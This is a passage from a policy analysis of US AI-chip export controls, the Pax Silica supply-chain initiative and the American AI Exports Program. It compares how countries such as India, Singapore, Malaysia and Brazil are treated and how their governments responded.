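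Still, a downloaded model needs hardware to run on. Holding one copy of a model with a trillion 8-bit weights in memory takes 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, and serving a whole country takes thousands. Expulsion would therefore hurt a government that wanted AI throughout its economy, unless it could get enough Chinese-made chips. O'Keefe accepts that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken his plan unless China joined.

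### The nuclear bargain

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In exchange, they may share in peaceful nuclear technology. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the UAE accepted stricter terms. It gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, the two main routes to bomb material, in return for American cooperation on nuclear power. A South Korean company then built its reactors, using some American technology.

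That agreement is a useful precedent because the UAE accepted a lasting limit on what it could do with a technology, as well as rules about guarding it. The restriction was easy to define because an enrichment plant is a large industrial facility with few other purposes, and inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb. Computing power has no equivalent threshold, since a cluster large enough to train a dangerous model can also run a hospital system or a search engine.

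Another difference is that AI models can be copied. A state that diverts uranium has only the amount it took, but a stolen or published model can be running in a hundred countries the same day. A safety club's work would also be closer to that of an aviation or medicines regulator than to the IAEA's. The IAEA's main task is to detect whether a government is secretly making weapons, while the club would have to worry about accidents at companies that were following the rules.

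Nuclear history supports O'Keefe's warning about benefits that a recipient can keep. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. India made plutonium in the reactor and used it in its first nuclear test in 1974. Suppliers tightened their rules afterwards, but India already had the plutonium. A chip club would face the same problem with every cluster it had already delivered, at least until the processors wore out or became obsolete.

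## Trusted supply chains: Pax Silica and the American AI Exports Program

Since December 2025, the United States has led Pax Silica, a looser grouping of partners than O'Keefe's hypothetical club. Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace", aims to secure everything AI depends on, from minerals and electricity to chips and data centres. The State Department runs it, and its architect is Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs. A government that joins therefore deals with the State Department, while the Commerce Department decides on its access to chips.

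### What the declaration promises

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The text, which Australia's Department of Industry published as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), is about a page long and mostly uses cautious verbs. The signatories "encourage" joint work on AI models, networks, chips, manufacturing, transport, minerals and energy. They want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and act against dumping and overcapacity, which are common complaints about Chinese industry, though the text does not name China.

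They also support cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies. Under that wording, each government keeps its own export controls. CoCom went much further, since its members could veto one another's sales.

On access to technology, the signatories say only that they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. The declaration does not define a trusted partner, mention licences or promise any quantity of chips. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI Statement on Singapore's Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) calls the document non-binding, and it did not stop BIS from imposing a licence requirement on chips going to Singapore in November 2026, four days after Singapore signed a second Pax Silica declaration.

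NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* contains a stricter version of the first declaration, in which the signatories would build "only" trusted networks, free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". Those words are missing from the Australian text and from the Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration*, a copy posted in September 2026. The difference would matter to a country whose phone companies use a lot of Huawei equipment. It could not easily claim to meet the stricter wording, but the Australian and Lithuanian texts place no definite requirement on it.

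### Members, observers and a separate list of 35

Qatar and the UAE signed on to Pax Silica in January 2026, and India followed in February, during an AI summit in New Delhi. Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway signed in the spring. The Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica* listed 15 members, including Greece. At the second summit, in Washington on 25 June, the State Department announced nine new parties, including Argentina, Chile, Panama and Kazakhstan, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). That brought the total to 24, according to *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations*, by the news agency IANS (2026).

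The European Commission signed for the EU in the same week, and Italy joined at the end of July. By November the membership list had 27 names. The EU and 25 countries had signed, and the Netherlands takes part as a "non-signing partner".

The Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, are the most important non-members of Pax Silica, though both attend its meetings. Some Dutch officials and companies worry about further limits on technology exports to China, which would reduce ASML's sales.

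Much of the confusion about Pax Silica's membership numbers comes from a separate document, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, often called the AI Opportunity Statement. Thirty-five governments signed it at the June summit, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has posted it. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) gives 35 as the membership of Pax Silica, yet it also notes that Bahrain signed the statement without having joined. In August, ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* counted 25 signatories of the Pax Silica declaration and 35 of the statement.

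| Status | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory of the Pax Silica Declaration | 25 countries and the EU | A general promise to cooperate on supply chains |
| Non-signing partner or observer | The Netherlands, Taiwan, Canada, Estonia | Attendance at meetings |
| Signatory of the AI Opportunity Statement | 35 governments, including Bahrain | Shared views on AI policy, without membership of Pax Silica |
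| Signatory of the San Francisco Declaration | Ten countries | Five working groups on security and supply |

The signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement favour light regulation, joint research on energy and minerals, easier cross-border venture capital and wider access to computing power. They also agreed to explore exporting AI systems together. Like the declaration, the statement does not give anyone the right to buy chips.

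The Pax Silica declaration is vague enough for Helberg and the European Commission to sign it for nearly opposite reasons. Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026) relays a Financial Times interview in which Helberg contrasted "innovation sovereignty" with "digital sovereignty", the idea that a country should control its own technology. He argued that digital sovereignty leads countries to duplicate one another's investments. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) justified the EU's signature partly by saying that international cooperation would contribute to the bloc's "tech sovereignty", and mentioned a new plan to strengthen Europe's own chip supply.

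### Projects on paper and projects under way

The most concrete project is Pax Pass, a system for clearing valuable AI cargo through customs faster. Helberg announced it at the June summit with a $50 million commitment, according to the news agency ANI (2026) in *US Unveils PaxPass for AI Goods at Pax Silica Summit*. It would start in Panama. A shipper would register its cargo with a cryptographic record, which should make later tampering visible. Software would compare the manifest with customs declarations and shipping records to estimate the risk. Customs officers could then let servers from known manufacturers through quickly and spend their time inspecting cargo from unfamiliar companies.

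Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) reported that the State Department opened a competition on 12 August for applicants to build the system and closed it eight days later. The department expected to make up to three awards, each worth at most $50 million, but the public listing gave the total funding as $0. It told applicants that the money would cover both the Panama pilot and a possible expansion to other countries. By 17 November Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm an award or the start of operations.

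Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an article for the think tank ORF America, suggests that tracking cargo in real time could help enforce export controls. Tracking would make false paperwork riskier. But a system in Panama probably wouldn't cover shipments that reach China through Southeast Asia, the alleged route in the Super Micro case, so Asian ports would have to join. Bean notes that the second phase could include India and Indonesia, although Indonesia is not a member of Pax Silica. Even then, quick clearance at a port would not replace a US export licence or show who used the chips after delivery.

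On 26 March 2026 the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million of foreign aid for the Pax Silica Fund, which would support minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor infrastructure, and that it would work with Congress on the funding. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had provided or how much the department had spent.

Even the full $250 million would be small for these industries. It would pay for roughly a fifth of a single rare-earth refinery in Western Australia, whose cost the mining company Iluka has estimated at 1.7 to 1.8 billion Australian dollars. The fund would therefore depend on other investors. Bean names SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the UAE as proposed partners, and urges them to show early results.

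The largest plan is for a 4,000-acre (about 1,600-hectare) industrial hub at New Clark City in the Philippines, which could package chips, refine minerals and assemble electronics. A dispute over its legal status began in May 2026, a month after the Philippines joined Pax Silica. The head of the Philippine agency responsible for the site said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under US law and for American staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that the Philippines had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors.

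Farmers' groups also object to losing land, and environmental groups worry about water, electricity and waste. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reported mass protests against the hub in November. Supporters in the Philippines hope the hub will bring better-paid stages of production to a country that mostly supplies raw materials and simple assembly. Whether it does depends on which companies come, and Bean wrote that partnerships with American firms were not yet final.

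The Foundry School, a smaller project with Stanford University, will train workers for AI and advanced manufacturing. It may well produce results first because it does not need a port, a refinery or a land deal.

In February 2026 the UAE's G42 offered a monitoring system built on its Regulated Technology Environment as a model for other Pax Silica countries. According to Middle East AI News, the system would replace periodic audits with continuous cryptographic evidence. If BIS accepted such evidence when it reviewed licence applications, Pax Silica membership could begin to affect access to chips. The December declaration does not require partners to use G42's system, and G42 has an interest in presenting the system as effective because it wants to keep its own approval.

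### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the original seven members and the next three to join, Qatar, the UAE and India. The EU, Germany and the other later members did not sign.

The ten governments proposed five working groups:

- policies that encourage innovation;
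- the adoption of advanced AI;
- cooperation on supply chains;
- secure industrial hubs;
- the security and resilience of technology.

They also agreed on definitions of what needs protection. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), "sensitive technologies" include software, materials, components, knowledge and production processes whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks. "Critical infrastructure" includes energy, transport, communications, logistics and digital platforms.

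Common definitions are useful if governments write them into their own rules. Suppose Japan restricts the transfer of a technique for making chip materials, but another member treats it as ordinary engineering knowledge. A company could license the technique to a partner in the second country, where a restricted buyer could get it legally. The San Francisco Declaration gives the two governments a place to discuss that gap but doesn't require either to close it. Radar Digital notes that the text creates no treaty obligations or automatic trade restrictions.

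China's response was hostile. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the ten countries of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. The declaration bans no trade, so "blockading" seems too strong, although the working group on technology security could lead to tighter controls.

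### The draft letter about China

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping launched a rival grouping, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Kazakhstan joined the Chinese grouping soon after signing up to Pax Silica. Its decision caused alarm in Washington because it was the only country known to be in both and has large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips.

*The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Reuters report of 14 August on a draft State Department letter to the signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". It did not name China, but a US official explained the reasoning, according to *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026).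 The official doubted that a country can be a credible partner in one "technology ecosystem" while joining an initiative that China designed to promote another.

The letter's argument would have been weak. It was addressed to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, but the commitment it invoked came from the Pax Silica Declaration, which Bahrain, for one, had not signed. The declaration also does not forbid membership of other groups. The threatened penalty was exclusion from shared investment projects, which will matter little until those projects have money and contracts. A government under pressure to choose could also point out that BIS itself has been willing to consider some chip sales to China since January.

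The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the State Department would send it or whether the wording would change. The department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". It is unclear whether the department later sent the letter or, if it did, how governments answered. Kazakhstan, the country that prompted the draft, was still on the membership list in November.

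### What the American AI Exports Program sells

Pax Silica's members are also potential customers for American AI technology. The Carnegie Endowment describes the grouping as the front end of an effort to promote that technology abroad. The Commerce Department handles sales through the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented American technology as a route to "real AI sovereignty" for other countries and rejected global governance of AI.

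The programme promotes "full-stack" packages, which combine five layers:

- chips and servers, with storage, networking and cloud services;
- systems for collecting and labelling data;
- AI models;
- security for the models and the systems around them;
- applications for a particular purpose, such as medicine or farming.

A health ministry could, for example, hire one group of companies to provide a service that helps doctors read X-rays. The group would supply the servers, the model and the software together, which is convenient for a ministry with few engineers but makes it harder to replace one supplier later.

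PolicyRisk's *Commerce Calls AI Wizards to Export American Brainpower Globally* (2026) summarises the official call for proposals, which ran from 1 April to 30 June 2026. Each consortium needed an "anchor member" organised under US law with its main place of business in the United States. A company that owned an AI model in the package had to be at least 51% owned and controlled by Americans. If the model was open-weight, its owner did not have to meet this test as long as the company handling deployment, fine-tuning and support did, which may allow models from other countries.

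Commerce also presumed that hardware was sufficiently American if US content made up at least 51% of its value. A package with $200 million of hardware would therefore need at least $102 million of US content. If Korean memory, Taiwanese assembly and Japanese cooling equipment came to $90 million, the remaining $110 million of US content, or 55%, would be enough. Processors are harder to count because Nvidia designs them in California but most are made in Taiwan, so the result could depend on how a consortium divides their value between the two.

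If Commerce approves a package, the US government may lobby foreign buyers, introduce the companies to foreign governments, refer them to federal lenders and give their export licence applications priority. Officials offer this support at their discretion, "when in the U.S. interest", and do not guarantee a licence, a loan or a contract. The consortium pays to prepare its own proposal.

The programme therefore eases licensing only by giving applications priority. A package for a hospital in Warsaw would gain little from this, because chips for most Polish buyers already need no licence. The same package in Riyadh would need one, and BIS would decide sooner but could still refuse. Priority could be valuable to a builder with an idle site, but it is a much weaker benefit than the licence-free access BIS has given named companies in the UAE.

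Commerce planned to check each proposal for completeness within 14 business days and decide on complete ones within another 60 days. On that timetable, a complete proposal filed on the last day should have received an answer by about 19 September. It is not clear which packages, if any, Commerce has approved.

Foreign companies have a smaller role in the American AI Exports Program than the diplomacy might suggest. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) reports that Pax Silica signatories will get "concierge" help buying American AI products, but that foreign companies appear to be ineligible to join a consortium. In February, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios announced a National Champions Initiative to include partner countries' companies in American packages. The Atlantic Council found no mention of the initiative in the guidance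 Commerce issued a month later.

Korean memory can go into a package, and Korea can buy the finished product, but a Korean company apparently cannot help lead the sale. This is an odd position for governments that agreed in June to explore exporting AI technology jointly.

### Is a loose group better than a binding one?

Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026) quotes Helberg calling Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy". There is a good argument for this approach. No member has a veto like Russia's in the Wassenaar Arrangement, two members can start a project without the others taking part, and a country can join because it does one thing well.

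The Atlantic Council lists Pax Silica's focus on what each member can contribute as one of three differences from earlier efforts. Japan and South Korea make chips and chip materials, Australia has minerals, India has engineers, and the UAE and Qatar have energy and capital. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the UAE, India and Singapore were second-class partners solely because Washington trusted them less with advanced chips. In Pax Silica they can be valuable for other reasons. Bean makes a similar case for a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which Washington adds separate bilateral deals to the common declaration to make use of each partner's strengths.

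The same hub-and-spoke design leaves the group open to the criticism that it is transactional, because the United States is party to every deal and each partner bargains with it alone. India and Japan could achieve more if they negotiated jointly over access to American technology, but the December declaration does not help them do so. Bean acknowledges that critics also find the initiative unfocused and inconsistent, since it leaves out Canada and Mexico, two of the closest US trading partners.

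The complaint about results is harder to answer. Pax Silica more than tripled its membership in just over six months, but a government can easily sign a page of non-binding text. Building a refinery takes years and requires a committed buyer for its output. After the June summit, Bean found "few tangible outcomes" and asked for investment announcements, mineral purchase agreements or congressional funding by the first anniversary in December 2026. A Senate committee has asked the State Department for a strategy covering Pax Silica, but the request is in an explanatory statement and provides no money.

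The Atlantic Council's early warning that Australia and India could not meet the group's needs for minerals on their own is weaker now that Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan have joined. Its proposal for a fund to build processing plants in the countries that mine the minerals is still relevant, because China's control of the market comes largely from refining, and a member that ships raw ore abroad does not reduce China's control.

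A treaty would have taken much longer to negotiate, and the Netherlands would have been very unlikely to sign one, since it would not sign even a non-binding text. But a company deciding whether to build a plant around Pax Silica has to plan for the next ten or twenty years. The Atlantic Council argues that members must see value in the group "beyond the next three years", roughly the time left in President Trump's term when it wrote. Partners have already seen the Trump administration drop its predecessor's AI Diffusion Rule within months.

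## What middle powers must offer, and what keeps them out

Middle powers are states with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot supply their own advanced AI chips and do not set the terms of access. Some get these chips on much easier terms than others, though no country has gained a legal right to them by signing the Pax Silica Declaration. The US government has published some of its reasons for treating countries differently, and outsiders have to infer the rest from its decisions.

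### Conditions on paper

The clearest conditions apply to goods other than AI chips. The AUKUS exemption and the 2024 exception for quantum and semiconductor items both require a partner country to have export controls comparable to those of the United States, so a government can see what is required, change its law and expect something in return.

BIS rewarded legal alignment again in December 2024, when it extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment made abroad. It exempted about 30 countries, so companies there could continue to deal mainly with their national licensing authorities. The exempt countries included Japan and the Netherlands, which had both restricted exports of such equipment in 2023, and also Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. The exemption did not cover South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

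Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule and almost reversed this ranking. The rule put South Korea and Taiwan in the top tier for AI chips and Poland, Portugal and Switzerland in the middle tier. BIS had named protection against diversion as one of its two criteria, but the quality of export-control law cannot explain both lists. A better explanation is that Taiwan fabricates the processors and South Korea makes most of the memory used with them, although BIS never published the supply of a scarce input as a condition.

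The November 2026 rule gives a reason to treat a country worse, the risk of diversion, but no reason to treat one better. For Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the Bureau of Industry and Security calls this risk "higher-than-normal" in its summary and "unacceptable" later in the rule. These are different tests, since a risk can be higher than normal and still acceptable, and the rule sets no measure for either. The United States could also downgrade a country's general status under its export controls if that country tolerates evasion. For Singapore, a downgrade could affect trade in goods unrelated to AI.

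### What seems to have counted

Defence ties helped the UAE, according to BIS, but they did not keep Thailand or Brazil off BIS's November list. Thailand has been a major non-NATO ally of the United States since 2003 and Brazil since 2019. That designation mainly brings advantages in defence trade and research, whereas the UAE had recently helped in a war.

Pledges to invest in the United States have an equally mixed record. The UAE has pledged $1.4 trillion, about two and a half times its annual economic output. Saudi Arabia has pledged almost $1 trillion, slightly less than a year's output, but still has no list of companies that can receive chips without a licence. Few middle powers could match these pledges. Malaysia's economy produces roughly $450 billion a year, so a pledge as large relative to output as the UAE's would come to more than $1.1 trillion.

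Washington has published limits on companies' dealings with Chinese suppliers and customers, but it has not published a general condition of this kind for countries. G42 had to cut its ties with Huawei. The UAE reached country group A:5 even though Emirati phone companies had built 5G networks with Huawei equipment. This suggests that it was enough to separate the AI data centres from Chinese suppliers.

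Cheap power and land attract data-centre companies, but there is little sign that they improve a country's legal position. Malaysia has drawn nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) puts the combined maximum demand of its 117 data centres at about 23,500 megawatts, almost five times the planned capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus. Many of the projects may never reach their maximum, but even a fraction of that demand would make Malaysia a major host, and BIS still classed it as a diversion risk.

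### Ten countries compared

The table below covers the licence requirement that depends on destination. Chinese-owned buyers need a licence in all ten places.

| Country | January 2025 tier | Country group | Destination licence in December 2026? | Pax Silica Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Top | A:6 | No | Observer |
| India | Middle | A:5 | No | Signed February 2026 |
| Poland | Middle | A:5 | No | Through the EU, which signed in June 2026 |
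| Philippines | Middle | B | No | Signed spring 2026 |
| UAE | Middle | A:5 since July 2026 | Yes, except for approved entities | Signed January 2026 |
| Singapore | Middle | A:6 | Yes, except for American companies | Signed December 2025 |
| Malaysia | Middle | B | Yes, except for American companies | No known signature |
| Brazil | Middle | B, with A:2 and A:4 | Yes, except for American companies | No known signature |
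| Qatar | Middle | D:4 | Yes | Signed January 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | Middle | D:4 | Yes | No known signature |

Membership of Pax Silica is a poor guide to chip access. India, the Philippines, Singapore and Qatar have all signed, but only the first two are exempt from the destination licence requirement. Taiwan has not signed, and its buyers do not need a destination licence either. Even members with easy access had it before they joined. Most buyers in India and the Philippines could already receive chips without a licence when their governments signed.

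Country groups predict access somewhat better, mainly because the November rule, according to Morrison Foerster, restored the requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The groups do not explain why Taiwan and Singapore, both in A:6, have different terms, or why the Philippines is treated better than Malaysia when both are in group B. The alleged smuggling routes explain more, because most of the large cases ran through Singapore, Malaysia and their neighbours.

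Even that explanation does not account for Taiwan, which BIS left off the list although two defendants in the Super Micro case were based there. BIS had a strong practical reason to do so, because restricting Taiwan would disrupt the production of the chips themselves.

### India's path

India spent a decade building the kind of record that earns a country easier access under US export rules. It became a Major Defense Partner in 2016 and joined three of the four main export-control regimes between 2016 and 2018. The United States then gave it top-tier access to the Strategic Trade Authorization licence exception, even though India remained outside the fourth regime, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, partly because China opposed its membership.

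None of this got India into the top tier for AI chips. BIS eased controls on three Indian nuclear organisations by removing them from the Entity List on 15 January 2025, the same day the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped India's imports of AI chips, appeared in the Federal Register. India's allocation would have covered about 21,900 B200s over three years. A 1-gigawatt data centre, the scale the Indian conglomerate Reliance has planned at Jamnagar, would need about 500,000. Reliance could have sought validated end-user status, but only by accepting American security conditions and ceilings.

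India escaped the cap because the Trump administration abandoned the rule for everyone. In *Trump administration’s AI export shake-up* (2025), King & Wood Mallesons expected country-by-country negotiations to replace it. India's negotiations with Washington then went badly. In August 2025 the United States raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50%, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil, and in December India was not among the first Pax Silica signatories.

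Relations improved in early 2026. In January, the new US ambassador announced that India would be invited to join Pax Silica. In February, the two governments published a framework for a trade deal that would lower the US tariff on Indian goods to 18%, and said they would significantly increase trade in technology products, including graphics processors. India signed the Pax Silica Declaration later that month. By November, it was one of the ten governments that had signed the San Francisco Declaration.

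This sequence suggests that the dispute over tariffs and oil mattered more to the timing than any change in Indian export controls. India also stayed off the November list despite a diversion case of its own. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that a Mumbai pharmaceutical company had shipped Russia more than 1,000 high-end Dell servers, some with advanced Nvidia or AMD chips. India is a huge market, and Washington wants it as a counterweight to China, so BIS would do serious diplomatic damage by calling it a diversion risk.

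### Export laws that stop short

Many allies lack the legal power to copy American chip controls. Their laws usually follow the lists agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement and the other control regimes, and the total processing performance (TPP) threshold for AI chips is not on the Wassenaar list. A government needs separate authority to control an item unilaterally, stop a shipment in transit or restrict a named buyer. Hardly any country has an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule.

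The EU's common export control regulation lets a member state add national controls for reasons of public security, and the Netherlands used this power in 2023 to require licences for some of ASML's older lithography machines. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its own control list that year. Taiwan put Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on its list of restricted companies in June 2025. All three governments could extend existing laws without negotiating a treaty.

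Indonesia was in a weaker position. It had rules for particular goods, such as nuclear materials, but as late as 2025 it lacked a comprehensive law on strategic trade, which the Philippines had passed in 2015. Taken alone, this difference would fit the November list, which includes Indonesia but not the Philippines.

BIS added Malaysia and Singapore to the list even though both already had export control laws. Singapore had long controlled transit and brokering as well as exports. Malaysia had used a general clause in its Strategic Trade Act to create its 2025 permit for American AI chips, and that October it had signed a trade agreement with the United States that included cooperation on export controls. Other governments could reasonably conclude that passing a law helps only if Washington also believes that officials enforce it.

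### Chinese customers in Malaysia

Malaysia's data-centre boom depended on both the United States and China. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about US$30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing, 35.2% of the national total. Across all industries, the United States was the largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, and China and Singapore each contributed around 38 billion.

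The investment figures probably understate the role of Chinese demand, because an American or Malaysian owner can build for a Chinese tenant. A former project manager told Mustaffa that some operators had signed electricity contracts for far more capacity than they immediately needed and reserved half of it for Chinese clients. He thought up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. This is one anonymous source's estimate, but a property consultant in the same article also expected projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers to struggle for funding.

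Most of that business was legal when the operators planned it. The South China Morning Post reported that the best American chips might also have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia for almost a year before the BIS guidance of May 2026. One industry source put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. If the ownership test applied throughout that period, as Crowell & Moring (2026) read the guidance, some of those sales may have been illegal. Either way, Malaysian officials could not have been expected to enforce an American requirement that American exporters found unclear.

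### Singapore's demotion

Singapore had the most to lose from a reputation as a transit hub. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there. Multinational companies often centralise their invoices in the city, so the gap is not evidence of smuggling, but it means that many chips invoiced to Singapore never pass through its customs.

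In May 2025 King & Wood Mallesons thought the end of the AI Diffusion Rule had created an opening for Singapore, but warned that Southeast Asian countries through which chips had reached China would need to "tread carefully". Singapore later signed both Pax Silica declarations, the second on the date on the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November rule.

Singapore denies that it has been lax. Its Ministry of Home Affairs said the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in the Super Micro case (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). American prosecutors may have had reasons to protect their evidence before an indictment. But if the ministry is right, Washington withheld help that could have exposed diversion through Singapore,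 then imposed a licence requirement over that diversion.

Singapore's demotion is partial because it is still in Country Group A:6 and the licence requirement falls mainly on local and other non-American operators. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, calls the result a two-tier environment.

### Size, electricity and money

A small population does not by itself keep a country out. New Zealand, with just over 5 million people, was in the top tier in January 2025, as were Ireland, Norway, Denmark and Finland. Switzerland, with 9 million, was not, although it already ran a large installation, the Alps supercomputer in Lugano, with more than 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Switzerland lacked New Zealand's close intelligence partnership with the United States and, unlike the other four countries, belonged to neither NATO nor the EU. BIS never said whether any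 of these factors affected its decision.

Small markets are at a disadvantage when suppliers decide which buyers to serve first. A supplier with too few chips can supply one American cloud company or several dozen universities and start-ups, and the cloud company needs only one contract and one set of checks. If the sale also needs a licence, the paperwork for 500 chips can be much the same as for 50,000.

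Singapore had the capital, skilled staff and trusted legal system to host data centres, but electricity limited their growth before export controls did. The government paused new projects from 2019 to early 2022 because of the power and land they used, and much of the demand moved across the border to Johor.

Brazil, by contrast, has plentiful hydroelectric and wind power but less money to spend on AI infrastructure. Its 2024 national AI plan provided 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) over roughly four years. Buying 50,000 processors at $30,000 each would cost $1.5 billion, not including the building to house them.

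The November rule now affects how Brazil can fill that gap. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the rule could disrupt the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer and the private data centres that Brazil hopes to attract through Redata, a tax scheme. The government would need a licence to buy its own machine, but could rent the same processors from an American cloud company in São Paulo without waiting for one. The rule therefore favours the form of investment that leaves Brazil owning the least.

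### Rules written elsewhere

Having no vote on the rules is an obstacle for every middle power. Washington can change access to chips with a regulation that takes effect on publication, as it did in November. Foreign governments may comment afterwards, on the same terms as any company or private citizen.

Diplomats may not know whom to lobby. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, so a government with excellent contacts in the Commerce Department could have missed the people drafting it. Pax Silica would have given it contacts in another department, State.

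### How the five governments responded

Singapore asked for exceptions without attacking the rule. Within hours, two ministries said in a joint statement that they were consulting companies and exploring with Washington how to arrange "trusted access" for Singaporean firms. They also said Singapore did not condone companies that used their association with the country to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, added that the relationship with the United States covered much more than one dispute.

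Malaysia's position shifted over three weeks. On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres should comply. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he was also seeking clarification from Washington about licences and services to third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government would notify the 117 approved projects once Washington had formally communicated the requirements. Exporters had to follow the rule from the next day, so waiting for formal notice would not have protected anyone.

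After BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, Malaysia's trade ministry told data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them with any services. This went further than the list's limits on supplying goods.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not stop Chinese or other investors from making chips there for their own markets, according to the Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He had told President Trump the same at a meeting in Manila. However, the condition he described would let American companies export chips made in Malaysia only to the United States. The November rule instead requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia or changing hands inside it. His acceptance therefore settles little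 about data centres, and the rule binds exporters whether Malaysia accepts it or not.

Five days later, Anwar asked two ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the damage, warning that tens of thousands of jobs could be affected, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

Brazil's government also began by assessing the impact of the US restriction on chip imports (Jornal de Brasília, *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips*, 2026). BIS named no other country in Latin America (Lucas, *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA*, 2026).

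Less is known about how Indonesia and Thailand answered, though Indonesia has at least one obvious interest in the details. In late 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the phone company Indosat had acquired about 2,300 Blackwell processors for a data centre in Jakarta, and that the intended customer was a Shanghai AI company. At 36,000 TPP each, the processors total almost seven times the November threshold. If the arrangement is still running, it needs a licence by 17 February 2027.

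### Ways to bargain

Countries that control a chokepoint in the chip supply chain have fared best. The Netherlands was in the top tier, has no destination licence requirement today and has suffered no visible penalty for declining to sign the Pax Silica Declaration. South Korea obtained a promise of more than 260,000 Nvidia processors in October 2025, but it had also pledged $350 billion of investment in the United States, so its memory industry does not fully explain the promise. The chokepoint has to be hard to replace. Malaysia tests and packages about 13% of the world's chips, but companies can move that work elsewhere, and it did not keep Malaysia off the list. Even Dutch leverage is limited, because ASML's machines contain American components, which Washington can use to restrict sales.

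Working with both the United States and China has brought countries investment more reliably than access to chips. Malaysia earned billions from American and Chinese companies until November 2026, but even before then it had limited freedom to deal with both. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system using 3,000 Huawei processors, and her office withdrew the remarks within about a day as American officials took notice. Kazakhstan has stayed in Pax Silica after joining China's rival grouping, but it is in D:1 and its buyers need licences for advanced chips. The UAE got its exemption only after G42 had sided with the United States.

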